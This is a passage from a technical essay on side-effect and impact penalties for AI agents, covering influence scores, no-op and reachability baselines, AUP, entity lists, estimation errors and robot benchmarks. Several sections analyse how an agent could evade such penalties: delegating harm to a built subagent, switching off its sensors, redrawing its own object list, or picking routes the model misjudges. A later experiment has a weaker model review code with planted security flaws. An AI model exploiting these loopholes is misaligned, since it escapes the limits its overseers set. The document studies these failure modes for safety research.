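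The influence score can also cover several steps, by measuring how much knowing the present action helps predict an object's state some steps later. The designer then has to decide what to assume the agent does in between. If it takes three random actions before the wind strikes, and each has a one in four chance of closing the door and no chance of reopening it, the door stays open with probability (¾)³, or 42%. Opening the door then appears less than half as risky as it is for an agent that walks away and leaves it open.

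Seitzer and colleagues suggest a different extension for future work, detecting objects' influence on one another. They call it a prerequisite for identifying an agent's influence over several steps. In the example, the action affects the door and the door affects the vase, so a program could follow the arrows from one local causal graph to the next. It could also trace damage through an exempt object, such as the jar that rolls into a vase.

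Their score does not directly measure the door's influence on the vase, because it fixes the whole current state, including the door, and varies only the action. Measuring that influence requires choosing which door positions to compare and what probability to give each one. A chain of arrows also does not guarantee that the first variable influences the last. Suppose the agent can move the door only between ajar and wide open, and the wind gets in either way. The agent affects the door, and the vase depends on whether the door is shut, but the agent's actions make no difference to the vase.

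### When every movement changes everything

Counting effects further into the future also means counting some that nobody cares about. Lindner and colleagues describe chaotic environments where any movement changes the whole state. In these environments, an agent with an impact penalty either does nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to move, has too little reason to avoid real damage.

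Suppose an agent works in a garden with 500 fallen leaves, and any disturbance to a leaf doubles at each step. If an action shifts the leaves by 1 millimetre, after 10 steps they will be about a metre from where they would otherwise have been. If the penalty compares two predicted futures, every action receives a penalty of 500, 1 for each leaf, and an action that also breaks a vase receives 501. An agent that earns at most 2 points per step will move only if the penalty weight β is below 0.004, and breaking the vase then adds less than 0.004 points to the weighted penalty.

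According to Lindner and colleagues, this matters most when the environment is sensitive to actions an agent needs for almost any task, such as moving. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, does less harm because the agent can do without them. The researchers also expect the problem to get worse as agents get better at predicting their effects in detail. Limiting this ability would be a poor solution, since agents need it to avoid side effects.

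Describing the world more coarsely helps to some extent. For example, the designer could record the number of leaves on the lawn instead of each leaf's position. But some sensitivity remains even in coarse descriptions, such as those of tomorrow's weather. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced agent might refine its own description to predict better.

Their proposal to compare probabilities instead of particular histories works better here. One distribution results from the agent's actions and the other from the baseline actions, and both average over every disturbance that does not come from the agent. Gusts of wind also disturb the leaves, with effects that double just as fast. After 20 steps a leaf could be anywhere in the garden, whatever the agent did, so the two distributions almost coincide. The leaves therefore add almost nothing to the penalty, while the broken vase still adds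 1.

The no-op form already compares distributions, so it can use this method with rollouts of any length. But the penalty depends on what the agent knows. If its sensors and model were good enough to predict every gust, each distribution would shrink to a single outcome and the penalty for the leaves would again be 500. An agent could therefore lower its penalty by leaving its sensors off.

The proposal also conflicts with *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, which advises comparing outcomes on the same occasion. In the garden, following that advice would bring back the full penalty for every leaf.

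### Machines that act later

An agent can also cause delayed effects by building or starting a machine. Suppose a robot switches on a sweeping machine, which then topples ten vases, one per step. As with the visitor who broke vases at the robot's request, the one-step no-op form gives a penalty of at most 1 for switching the machine on and none for the vases, whereas the robot would get a penalty of 10 for toppling them by hand.

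Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has a similar problem, which Stuart Armstrong worked out in a series of posts. His example in *Appendix* is a robot that has to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Reaching any of certain squares along the corridor permanently gives the robot the ability to teleport. To prevent this, the designer gives the robot an auxiliary goal of reaching a red button accessible only by teleporting. Any step towards or away from a teleporting square changes how soon the robot could reach the red button, and so adds to the penalty. With a large enough penalty weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporting square.

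Now suppose the robot builds a second robot. While building, it stays two moves from a teleporting square and its quickest route to the red button does not change, so it receives no penalty. It then does nothing for the rest of the episode, so its action is the same as the no-op and the penalty under the stepwise baseline is zero. The second robot, which has no penalty of its own, teleports to the blue button. This plan is better than walking to the blue button whenever the walk would take at least three steps longer than building the second robot.

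*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) extends the argument to other designs. Inaction rollouts restrict the second robot because the first robot does in fact do nothing, so the simulated future matches the real one. The penalty then amounts to a comparison with inaction since the second robot's creation. Armstrong concludes that a second robot can still be used to avoid much of a penalty on gains in ability, but not a penalty on losses. He therefore thinks the loophole undermines AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, much more than RR, which is meant to keep states reachable.

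Armstrong traces the loophole to the fact that these penalties depend on what the agent itself could do in the future. The agent can lower them by restricting itself, for instance by making itself unable to turn while it walks past the red button. Including the second robot's abilities in the measure would require a way to recognize that robot. Armstrong asks how a program would distinguish a rolling boulder from a robot that always goes straight ahead.

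The state form has the same weakness, since a robot that builds a helper and then disables its own arm has no influence over the vase that the helper topples. The no-op form measures changes in objects instead of abilities, and it avoids this weakness if its rollouts are long enough. Each action's penalty is at least the difference that the action makes, if inaction follows, to any one object's distribution at the end of the job. Replacing inaction with the robot's real actions, one at a time, leads from a world where it did nothing to the real one. The differences made by these steps add up to at least the whole difference between the two worlds, so the expected penalties do too. Switching on the sweeping machine incurs a penalty of 10 for the vases, because they fall in the rollout.

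This guarantee holds only if the rollouts last until the end of the job and the model correctly predicts what the machine will do. If the rollouts cover 50 steps, they miss the effects of a machine that waits for 51. The total can also exceed the lasting damage by any amount, as it did for the agent that closed the door.

Armstrong's examples are worked out by hand, and he admits that in richer settings the second robot would have to satisfy many constraints at once. Even so, one reply called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". Another suggested that the loophole exists because the penalty does not distinguish between people and machines the agent has built. The no-op form has the same problem within a single step. It does not penalize the agent for what its machine does next, for the same reason that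 it does not penalize the agent for a customer eating sushi.

The second commenter also imagined a couple, Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase, and asked who is responsible. The answer depends on Carl's age, among many other things, and the commenter inferred that a robust measure would have to build in facts about its particular environment. Another reply called responsibility a distraction and said that simple measures already scale to complex environments. For the no-op form, the answer depends on the length of the rollouts. Alice and Bob are not penalized for the vase if the rollouts last one step, but if the rollouts cover Carl's whole life, they are penalized for everything he ever breaks, because he would not exist without them.

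## How the division of the world into objects changes the penalty

The list of entities, like the length of a rollout, can change the penalty without changing anything in the world. Suppose one switch controls 100 lamps, all of them off, and an agent is equally likely to flip the switch or leave it alone. If the designer records the lighting as one entity, the influence score is 1 bit. If the designer records each lamp separately, each lamp has a score of 1 bit and the sum is 100 bits. Likewise, the no-op form gives a penalty for flipping the switch of 1 with the single entity and 100 with separate lamps. The figures in this section follow from the definitions, not from experiments.

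Lowering β would make up for the longer list, but β also applies to everything else the agent might disturb. When the lamps count as separate objects, the agent is penalized as much for turning on the light as for breaking 100 vases.

The list of objects can also reverse an agent's choice between two plans. On the shelf with the flour, the no-op form gives a penalty of 3 for moving the jars and 1 for breaking the vase, so the robot breaks the vase. If the designer records the vase as a neck, a handle, a body and a base, breaking it changes all four and the penalty rises to 4, so the robot moves the jars. If the designer then records each jar and its lid separately, the penalty for moving the jars rises to 6, and the robot breaks the vase again.

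Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry on limiting an AI's effects, says a measure of impact should work whether the AI models the world as atoms, as quarks or as something like the moves of a chess game. A sum over entities fails this test. Carrying a glass of water across a room moves one entity if the AI models the glass of water as a single object, but about 8 × 10²⁴ if it models each molecule separately.

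### When the sum counts too much

One alternative is to measure how much the action affects all the listed objects together. For n entities, this joint score is

C_joint(s) = I(S₁′, …, Sₙ′; A | S = s).

The chain rule for mutual information splits it into one term per entity. For two entities,

I(S₁′, S₂′; A | s) = I(S₁′; A | s) + I(S₂′; A | S₁′, s).

The last term is the information that the second entity gives about the action once the first is known. One lamp gives 1 bit, by showing whether the agent flipped the switch. The other 99 add nothing, so the joint score is 1 bit however the designer groups the lamps. Summing separate scores counts that bit 100 times, because each lamp is scored as if the others had not been seen.

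Under one condition, the sum can err only in this direction. The condition is that, for an observer who knows the current state and the action, the entities' next states are independent of one another. To prove the bound, write every score as a difference of entropies and subtract the joint score from the sum:

Σ Cⱼ(s) − C_joint(s) = [Σ H(Sⱼ′ | s) − H(S₁′, …, Sₙ′ | s)] − [Σ H(Sⱼ′ | A, s) − H(S₁′, …, Sₙ′ | A, s)]

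Entropies of independent variables add, so the condition makes the second bracket zero. The first bracket is never negative, because learning about one entity cannot increase the average uncertainty about another. The sum is therefore at least as large as the joint score, and the excess equals the sum of the entities' entropies minus their joint entropy. For the lamps, the excess is 100 − 1 = 99 bits.

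The sum is at most n times the joint score, because no single entity can reveal more about the action than all n together. For the lamps, the sum equals this maximum.

The condition holds in the causal graph that Seitzer and colleagues assume, where no entity affects another within a time step. They scored one chosen object at a time in their experiments, so double counting did not arise.

### When the sum counts too little

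Without the condition, the sum can miss an influence entirely. Let N be a random bit and A the agent's action, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One object's next state is S₁′ = N, and the other's is S₂′ = N XOR A, where XOR gives 0 if its two inputs are the same and 1 if they differ. The objects match if the agent chooses 0 and differ if it chooses 1.

For example, suppose a machine picks one of two drugs at random, fills a bottle with it and prints a label, all in one time step. The agent controls the printer and can either do nothing, which leaves the label correct, or make it print the wrong name. Whatever the agent does, each drug goes into half the bottles and each name appears on half the labels, so the drug and the label each have a score of 0. But anyone who looks at both can tell what the agent did, so the joint score is 1 bit.

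In the formula, the first bracket is (1 + 1) − 2, or 0. For an observer who knows the action, the drug and the label are each still uncertain, but seeing one reveals the other, so the second bracket is (1 + 1) − 1, or 1. The sum is 1 bit below the joint score. The action form and the no-op form also give 0, because the wrong name doesn't change the separate distributions of the drug and the label, so an agent with any of the three penalties could mislabel every bottle without penalty.

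Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use "redundancy" for information that several sources share and "synergy" for information that only their combination provides. The lamps are a case of redundancy, and XOR is a standard example of synergy. For two entities, the sum of their separate scores minus their joint score equals the co-information. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that Williams and Beer showed co-information to be redundancy minus synergy, so both can be present at once, whereas researchers had previously read a positive value as redundancy and a negative value as synergy.

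A sum can therefore equal the joint score by accident. Suppose the agent also chooses between a star and a circle, and stamps its choice on both the bottle and the label. If the four possible actions are equally likely, the bottle and the label each score 1 bit, all of it from the stamp. Their sum is 2 bits, which counts the stamp twice and leaves out the mislabelling. The joint score is also 2 bits, 1 from the stamp and 1 from the mislabelling.

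### Which objects are related in this way

The structure needs two objects that depend on the same random event, and an agent that controls how their states relate. For example, each of two traffic lights at a crossing may be green half the time while the agent decides whether they are green at the same moment. An agent may also decide whether a backup matches a file that other people keep changing, or whether a new key fits a lock with a random code. An encrypted message and its key can each look random, although together they reveal the text.

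The score is exactly zero only if the mix is even. If 90% of the bottles get the same drug, wrong labels change how often each name appears. The label's score is then 0.531 bits, and the sum is still well below the joint score of 1 bit. The no-op form gives 0.8 for a wrong label.

The current state must also omit the random event. If the machine fills the bottle one step before it prints the label, the state already records the drug when the agent acts. The wrong name then differs from the name that would have appeared, so the label alone scores 1 bit and the no-op form gives the full penalty of 1. Shorter time steps can therefore help.

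Longer rollouts bring the problem back. Suppose the printer is exempt, and the agent tampers with its settings before the machine picks a drug. In rollouts, each name appears on half the labels with or without the tampering, so the penalty is 0. The guarantee that the no-op form gains from long rollouts covers changes in any one object's distribution, but not changes in the relations between objects.

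### Other ways to combine the scores

A designer could replace the sum with the joint score or the largest single score, or weight the entities so that their weights add up to 1. The table compares these totals in bits. In its third row, every lamp has its own switch, and the agent sets all the switches at once, with every combination equally likely.

| What the agent controls, and how the designer lists it | Sum | Weighted sum | Largest score | Joint score |
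|---|---|---|---|---|
| One switch; the lamps as one entity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One switch; 100 separate lamps | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 switches; 100 separate lamps | 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| The printer; the drug and the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The printer; the drug and whether the label is right | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the joint score is the same for every list that describes the same situation. In the last two rows, one list gives the drug and the label, and the other gives the drug and whether the label is right. You can work out each list from the other, so they contain the same information, but their sums differ, at 0 and 1.

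The label and its correctness are each the XOR of the other with the drug, so their form gives no reason to call the label natural and its correctness artificial. Armstrong and Levinstein meet the same difficulty when they consider letting an AI extend its concept of low impact to new situations. They compare it with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour word that covers green things examined before a certain date and blue things otherwise. They report no easy way to tell natural categories from unnatural ones.

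However, the joint score has a serious fault, because once one object reveals the action, the others add nothing. If an observer writes down everything the robot does at the bench, the notes alone score 2 bits, and adding the vase to the list leaves the joint score at 2. The no-op form behaves similarly if it compares distributions over all the objects together. A robot that leaves a footprint on a carpet receives the maximum penalty of 1, so it can break a vase in the same step without increasing the penalty. Separate penalties for the carpet and the vase would add up to 2.

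Computing a joint score also requires a model that represents how objects vary together. The network that Seitzer and colleagues trained treats an object's coordinates as independent given the action. A network that treated the drug and the label as independent in the same way would predict the same distributions under both actions, so the joint score would be 0.

Taking the largest score removes the double counting of the lamps but also ignores additional damage. Sweeping three jars off a shelf in one step is penalized no more than sweeping off one. If a robot has 3.33 bits of influence over a cup, its penalty is 3.33 bits whether or not it can also reach a vase over which it would have the same influence. The penalty also still depends on how the designer lists the objects. For a pen with 1,024 possible places on a desk, arranged in 32 rows and 32 columns, the score is 10 bits. If the designer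 records the row and the column separately, the largest score is 5 bits, while the sum stays at 10.

Weights work better if the designer divides an object's weight among its parts. A vase with a weight of 1 could become four parts with a weight of ¼ each. Under the no-op form, the penalty is then 1 for smashing the vase and ¼ for chipping its handle, which is more sensible than a penalty of 4 for smashing it. But the designer must know which parts belong together and how much the whole matters. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna thought it "probably not possible" for an impact measure to be useful without taking account of human values. Weights also leave the penalty for the drug and the label at zero, since any weight multiplied by zero is zero.

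Another option is a hierarchy of parts with a joint score at every level. An entry for the whole bottle, including its contents and label, would score 1 bit and detect the mislabelling. This works only when related objects share a branch below the top. If the hierarchy places drugs in one branch and labels in another, only the entry for everything includes both, and that entry has the fault of the joint score. Each level also counts the same influence again. If the 100 lamps are in ten groups of ten, with one entry for all the lighting, flipping the single switch scores 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 bits.

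Adding every pair of objects to the penalty would avoid the problem of branches but would miss relations that involve three objects at once. For example, a secret can be split into three random-looking parts so that any two of them reveal nothing about it. Scoring every possible group is infeasible because 100 objects form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ groups.

Williams and Beer's method avoids the double counting by dividing the joint information into terms for what each object reveals alone, what several reveal redundantly and what only a combination reveals. None of the terms is negative, and they add up to the joint score. A designer could penalize synergy without penalizing redundancy repeatedly, but the number of terms grows from 4 for two objects to 18 for three and 7,579 for five. The later paper on redundancy and synergy notes that some parts of the framework are more widely accepted than others.

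### Recording less detail

A penalty may cover changes that nobody cares about if the state is described at the wrong level of detail. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing. A penalty on distance from the starting state rises and falls as the blades turn if the state records their angle, but stays at zero if the state records only that the fan is on.

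The fan adds nothing to an influence penalty under either description as long as the robot cannot affect it. If the robot brushes the fan and delays the blades by a quarter turn, though, the no-op form gives a penalty of 1 when the state records the blades' angle and 0 when it records only whether the fan is on, so the coarser description is better here.

Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world coarsely, using millions or billions of measurements. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values for all these variables count as the same. The variables need not be important or even precisely defined, as long as they are so numerous and diverse that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The designer must leave out anything tied too closely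 to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but could include that of the surrounding area.

One penalty Armstrong and Levinstein suggest compares the probability of each combination of values if the AI is switched on with its probability if the AI is not, and takes the largest difference. Each additional random variable makes this difference smaller. Suppose the variables are whether a vase is standing and whether each of 20 flickering lamps is on. The lamps have 1,048,576 equally likely patterns, so an AI that is certain to topple the vase changes the probability of each combination by only about one in a million. Its penalty is therefore about 0.000001, although the total variation distance between the same two distributions is 1. Armstrong and Levinstein leave room for other measures, and this example suggests that they need one.

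Lindner and colleagues illustrate the case for coarse features with an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop. The agent would do better to model broad groups of customers than every customer. Grouping customers can also correct an influence penalty. If a small price change alters each of 10,000 customers' chances of buying by 0.001, the no-op form of the penalty totals 10 when each customer is a separate entity, as much as for ten broken vases. The penalty cannot exceed 1 if the only entity is total sales.

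Coarse features can also hide harm. If the state records only the average temperature of a house, a robot can overheat the bedroom and chill the kitchen without a penalty. A coarse feature computed from the detailed state contains no more information about the action than the detailed state does, so coarsening an entity can lower its score but not raise it.

In the discussion *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*, one commenter predicted that an AI with a coarse-grained penalty would use enormous power to cancel its own chance effects and force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. The commenter argued that weighting the features differently would not change this. The objection applies to penalties that compare the world with a single alternative history. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare probabilities. In their example, an AI's choice of breakfast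 happens to sway a capricious voter in a very close election. The AI could not have predicted this effect, so its choice barely changes the probability of either result. The one-step no-op form of the penalty also gives the AI no reason to cancel past effects.

### Do the other penalties avoid the problem?

Relative reachability (RR) compares complete states, so its penalty does not depend on how the designer groups the lamps, or on whether the state records the label itself or whether the label is correct. RR can also penalize mislabelling. If nobody can change a label afterwards, a wrong label makes the state with the correctly labelled bottle unreachable. If there are four combinations of drug and label, and the baseline uses the same drug, the RR penalty is 0.25.

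The relative reachability (RR) penalty depends on which states the designer distinguishes. Toppling the vase at the bench has a penalty of 0.5, because three of the six states become unreachable. Suppose the vase holds a flower that the robot can turn to face ten directions while the vase stands. There are now 30 states with a standing vase and 3 with a toppled one, so the penalty is 30/33, or 0.91. If the state instead records ten arrangements of the broken pieces, and the robot can move between them, there are 3 states with a standing vase and 30 with a toppled one, so the penalty is 3/33, or 0.09. The state weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggest could correct both figures, but someone has to choose or learn them.

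*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an essay proposing attainable utility preservation (AUP), argues that impact is not about the identities of objects or any list of variables. AUP needs no such list, but its penalty can still depend on how the designer divides the world into auxiliary goals. With one goal for an intact vase and one for the lighting, toppling the vase gives a deviation of 10/2, or 5, as it did with the door goal. If the designer replaces the lighting goal with a goal for each of 100 lamps, the deviation falls to 10/101, or about 0.1.

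AUP can also miss the wrong labels if each goal concerns only the drug or only the label, because a wrong label is then, on average, as good as a right one for every goal. Goals that give a random reward to each complete combination almost always detect the difference, which is an advantage of the random goals in the gridworld experiments. In SafeLife, however, the auxiliary reward came from a neural network that compressed the whole scene into one number, so what AUP protected depended partly on which information about the scene that number preserved.

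### An agent that redraws its own objects

Nobody can list every object by hand in a large environment, so a designer might train a program to find them. In 2021 Seitzer and colleagues called learning causal variables from complex observations an open problem and expected their method to benefit from progress on it. An influence penalty depends more on such a program than their bonus does, because the penalty requires reliable descriptions of everything the robot should leave alone, not just of the object it should handle.

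Suppose the program treats things that always change together as one object. It would merge the 100 lamps, as the designer wants. But if one bulb burns out and somebody replaces it, that lamp has not always changed with the others, so the program would list it separately and the penalty for the switch would double. The program would also merge the drug and the label if it learned from correctly labelled bottles, and the score would then detect mislabelling. But if it learned from an agent that chose labels at random, the drug and the label would look unrelated, and the program would separate them. Random actions protect the influence score from a predictable agent, but here they would cause the program to identify the wrong objects.

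Worse, the agent may influence the list of entities. If the penalty helps train the network that defines them, training can lower the penalty by changing the network instead of the agent's behaviour. Merging the lamps reduces their total from 100 bits to 1, and leaving out the vase reduces its score to 0. The task reward does not prevent this, because the network can predict the reward just as well without the task-irrelevant entities.

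The designer can train the network separately to predict everything the sensors record, and then keep it fixed. This removes the incentive within training, but the agent can still change the network's input. If the network treats objects tied together as one, an agent could tie ten vases together and then topple them all for a penalty of 1 instead of 10. A fixed network may also fail to represent objects absent from its training data, and the agent could damage those without a penalty.

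An agent that can modify itself could avoid the penalty more directly, by changing its list of objects. Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates their penalty using its own method of estimating probabilities, and ask what happens if it changes that method or how it processes information beforehand. They reason that an AI committed to low impact should ensure that its later versions are equally committed, but they do not find this fully reassuring. Whether that commitment protects the vase depends on whether the AI judges a change by its present list of objects or by the one it would have afterwards. Removing the vase from the list would let the AI break it without penalty only if the AI used the later list, since breaking the vase would still count under the present one.

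A partial safeguard is to compute the penalty with several independent lists of objects, none of which the agent can change, and use the largest total. The agent would then gain from redrawing the objects only if the harm had a low penalty under every list. If one list includes the label and another includes whether the label is right, the penalty for mislabelling is 1. But using the largest total also keeps the worst overcounting, so the penalty for flipping the switch for the lamps would be 100 if any list included each lamp separately.

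## Estimating influence, and what has been tested

The penalties worked out so far require exact probabilities, which a real robot has to estimate from experience. Seitzer and colleagues call this a hard problem. One reason is that a robot moving through continuous space almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it cannot try each action there several times and count the results.

### From a learned model to a score

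The solution is a neural network that takes the current state and an action and predicts where the object will be one step later. The prediction is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a mean and a variance for each of the object's coordinates. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the object's actual next positions in the robot's recorded experience.

To score a state, the method draws K actions uniformly at random and predicts a bell curve for each. The average of these curves stands in for the object's average outcome over all actions. The estimated score is the mean divergence of the individual curves from that average:

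Ĉⱼ(s) = (1/K) Σᵢ D(p(sⱼ′ | s, aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ p(sⱼ′ | s, aₖ))

Seitzer and colleagues used 64 sampled actions to test how well the score detects influence, and 32 when training robots.

Even with a perfect network, the estimate is on average no higher than the true score, though it approaches that score as the number of sampled actions, K, grows. The estimate can't exceed log₂ K, which is 6 bits for 64 actions, so a robot with 10 bits of influence over a pen would appear to have at most 6. It can also miss rare actions. If only 1% of the robot's movements would topple a vase, 64 random draws include none of them 53% of the time, and the estimate is then zero. In their tests, the number of sampled actions made little difference to accuracy, but they expect it to matter in edge cases.

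The bell curve is a simplification too. If a push leaves a cup in place half the time and moves it 10 cm the other half, the best-fitting curve centres on 5 cm, where the cup never is. The divergence between one bell curve and an average of many also has no exact formula, so the method approximates it. When all 64 curves are identical, the true divergence is zero, but the approximation is about −0.33 bits for an object with three coordinates. The method replaces negative values with zero, which is correct in this case but also causes very weak influence to be recorded as zero.

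### Accuracy on a robot arm

The main test, published in 2021, used FetchPickAndPlace, a simulated robot arm that has to grasp an object and move it to a target. The table gives two standard measures of how well each method identified the states where the arm could affect the object. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random state with influence gets a higher score than a random state without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is, roughly, the share of flagged states that have influence, averaged over thresholds. Guessing would give about 0.45, because the arm had influence in 45.3% of the test states.

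| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Predicted uncertainty about the object | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Contact data from the simulator | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Attention weights of a Transformer network | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The labels recorded whether the arm could reach the object within one step, while contact data record only whether the arm touched it, so the poor result for contact data doesn't mean that the simulator failed to detect contacts. A designer who wants to penalize actual disturbances might prefer the contact data.

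The labels were approximate. Seitzer and colleagues moved the simulated arm to 133,000 starting positions, tried the largest movement in each direction and recorded where the arm ended up. They used these results to draw an ellipsoid around the gripper for each test state, and counted the arm as having influence if the object lay inside the ellipsoid or if contact followed. They acknowledge that this rule will sometimes be wrong.

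Accuracy fell gradually as noise in the observations increased. It also fell on recordings of an arm moving at random, where the arm had influence in only 3.3% of states. In one example episode, the gripper touched the object briefly and then hovered near it for several steps. The score stayed low while it hovered, although the labels marked the arm as still able to affect the object. A penalty based on this score would have been almost zero during those steps.

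### Influence as a bonus

With the influence score as its only reward, the simulated arm learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air. When Seitzer and colleagues added the score to a task reward as a bonus, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times faster than without it. A bonus that was too large outweighed the task reward.

They also used the score to decide which past episodes the robot should learn from most often. In one test, a rotating table carried the object without the arm, so the method had to separate the arm's influence from the table's. The robot again learned faster than with standard methods. This is encouraging for a penalty that should ignore changes the agent did not cause, although they did not report detection accuracy for the rotating table.

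In *CAIMAN*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) applied the bonus to a four-legged robot that pushes boxes with its body. One policy chooses the robot's velocity every 0.2 seconds, and another turns that velocity into leg movements. The reward has a term for getting the box to its target, a term that discourages abrupt changes in command, and the influence bonus, again estimated from 64 sampled actions.

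The robot starts with a simple rule for predicting how the box will move. If the robot is close to the box and heading towards it, the box moves along with the robot. Otherwise, the box stays put. A neural network then learns a correction for friction, walls and anything else the rule leaves out. In tasks where the robot had to push the box around walls, the combination succeeded, while the rule alone and the network alone failed. The combination also outperformed giving the robot a bonus for unfamiliar object states. With a cart on two fixed and two swivelling wheels, the combination reached a success rate of about 90%.

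The trained policy also worked on a real robot pushing a 5.5 kg box, without further training. An external motion-capture system tracked everything in the room, so the robot did not have to find the objects itself.

### Reversing the sign

A robot that seeks influence tends to correct its own mistakes. If the network wrongly predicts that a movement will shift the object, the robot tries the movement, sees the object stay still and learns from the result. Seitzer and colleagues count this as an advantage of exploring with the score. The consequences of penalizing influence instead of rewarding it are inferred from how the estimator works, not from experiments.

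A penalized robot avoids states where the network predicts influence, so it never discovers when those predictions are false. If the network wrongly predicts that walking past a shelf will shake the vases on it, the robot will always take a longer route to avoid the shelf.

Missed influence has the opposite effect, because the robot looks for the plan with the lowest penalty, which favors plans where the network has missed an influence. Suppose the robot can choose among 20 equally good routes, each within reach of a different vase, and the network has an independent 5% chance of missing the influence on each vase. The chance that at least one route appears to carry no penalty is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the robot will take such a route. With 100 routes the chance is over 99%. A network that is wrong about one vase in 20 can therefore be wrong about nearly every vase the robot approaches.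 The accuracy figures for the robot arm do not cover this case, since nobody trained that arm to find states with low scores.

Successfully avoiding objects can also make the model less accurate. If the vase never moves in the robot's recent experience, the network that best fits this experience predicts that no action can move it. The penalty then vanishes, the robot stops keeping its distance, and the network relearns the robot's influence only after the robot breaks the vase. In the 2021 setup, the robot's memory held 10,000 episodes, so the last accident would drop out after 10,000 episodes without another. The influence network stopped training at about the same point, which would prevent the forgetting but leave any later error uncorrected.

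An estimate that tends to be too low is relatively safe for a bonus, because the robot rarely earns a reward for influence it doesn't have, but a penalty needs an estimate that errs on the high side. A designer could train several networks and base the penalty on the highest of their estimates, but networks trained on the same experience are likely to underestimate the same risks. A rule like the one for the pushing robot might help more, since it predicts that a nearby object will move before the robot has ever hit one, though the learned correction could still cancel that prediction. The data could also be collected separately, by letting another robot knock things over in a simulator, so that the estimate wouldn't depend on the first robot having accidents.

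The no-op form needs predictions only for the chosen action and for doing nothing, so no actions have to be sampled. But it is sensitive to small errors when the network is overconfident. Suppose the network predicts an untouched cup's position with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and error alone makes its two predictions differ by 1 mm. The total variation distance between them is 0.38. A hundred such cups add 38 to the penalty, as much as 38 broken vases. With a standard deviation of 1 cm, the same error adds 0.04 per cup, or 4 in total. Yuan and colleagues fix the spread of the predictions in advance, and a designer could do the same to set how large a movement must be to matter.

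### Counting the objects a robot disturbs

A simulator can also record which objects moved, without a model of influence. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) does this for 80 household and office tasks, such as taking an apple out of a sink. A two-armed robot performs them in furnished rooms that are either uncluttered or have 6 to 15 extra objects placed where its arms would normally pass.

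The tests used two measures of harm. An object event occurs when any object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees). A furniture event occurs when the robot keeps pressing on fixed furniture with a force above 10 newtons. The tests covered three models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, all trained on the same 16,000 demonstrations.

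| Model | Success, clean / cluttered | Success with no event, clean / cluttered | Any event, clean / cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 50% / 40% | 47% / 28% | 9% / 39% |
| π0 | 60% / 47% | 56% / 33% | 15% / 45% |
| π0.5 | 70% / 61% | 66% / 48% | 12% / 32% |

Nearly all of the increase came from disturbed objects, not from furniture. Adding six objects roughly tripled the rate of events for the two models tested at each density, and adding more made only a modest difference. The model that was most capable in cluttered rooms also disturbed things least often. On longer tasks, the additional events occurred in episodes that failed anyway, so a side-effect measure that covered only successful runs would miss them.

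On a subset of 12 tasks, π0.5 completed 24% of cluttered episodes when all its training demonstrations came from clean rooms and 55% when they all came from cluttered ones. The share completed with no event rose from 16% to 38%. A planner that avoided collisions produced the demonstrations, so the model learned some care by imitating them, without any penalty.

Li and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks, including RoboEval and VLA-Arena, record contacts without distinguishing a cup nudged 2 mm from one swept off the table. Their own threshold excludes the nudge, but above it a cup that slides 2 cm still counts the same as one that falls to the floor, and an episode with one disturbed object counts the same as one with ten. Of the benchmarks they compare, only LIBERO-Safety also places obstacles in the robot's path.

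A penalty that counts disturbed objects would take less compute than an influence penalty and be harder to exploit, because it depends on what happened rather than on a prediction. In a still room, it should give nearly the same penalties as the no-op form. But it includes changes that the robot did not cause, as does the count of side effects in *Focused Skill Discovery*, and it gives no warning before the first accident.

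### Setting the weight from observed harm

Someone has to choose a penalty's weight, whatever the penalty measures. Overman and Bayati adjust the weight during use. Their penalty has the same form as attainable utility preservation (AUP), but any set of scores, such as ratings from several reviewers, can replace the auxiliary goals, and any safe baseline action can replace the no-op.

After each step the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates the weight λ:

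λ_new = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.3, a harmful step raises λ by 0.27 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.03, so nine harmless steps cancel one harmful step.

They prove that after T steps the average loss is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight large enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the excess over α is at most 11 percentage points after 100 steps and 1 point after 1,100. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. But it assumes that the baseline action never does harm, that every other action has a positive penalty, and that the system sees the true loss after each step. Delayed or noisy reports of harm loosen the bound.

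In the first experiment, a coding agent proposed three solutions to each of 300 real software problems. About half the time, the most thorough solution contained a deliberate security flaw. A weaker model reviewed each solution ten times, seeing only a few files from the project. The other experiments used two text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt others. The table shows how often the selected solution was flawed, or how often the player committed an avoidable violation.

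| Setting | No penalty | Target 5% | Target 10% | Target 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software problems | 55.0% | 5.0% | 9.7% | 14.0% |
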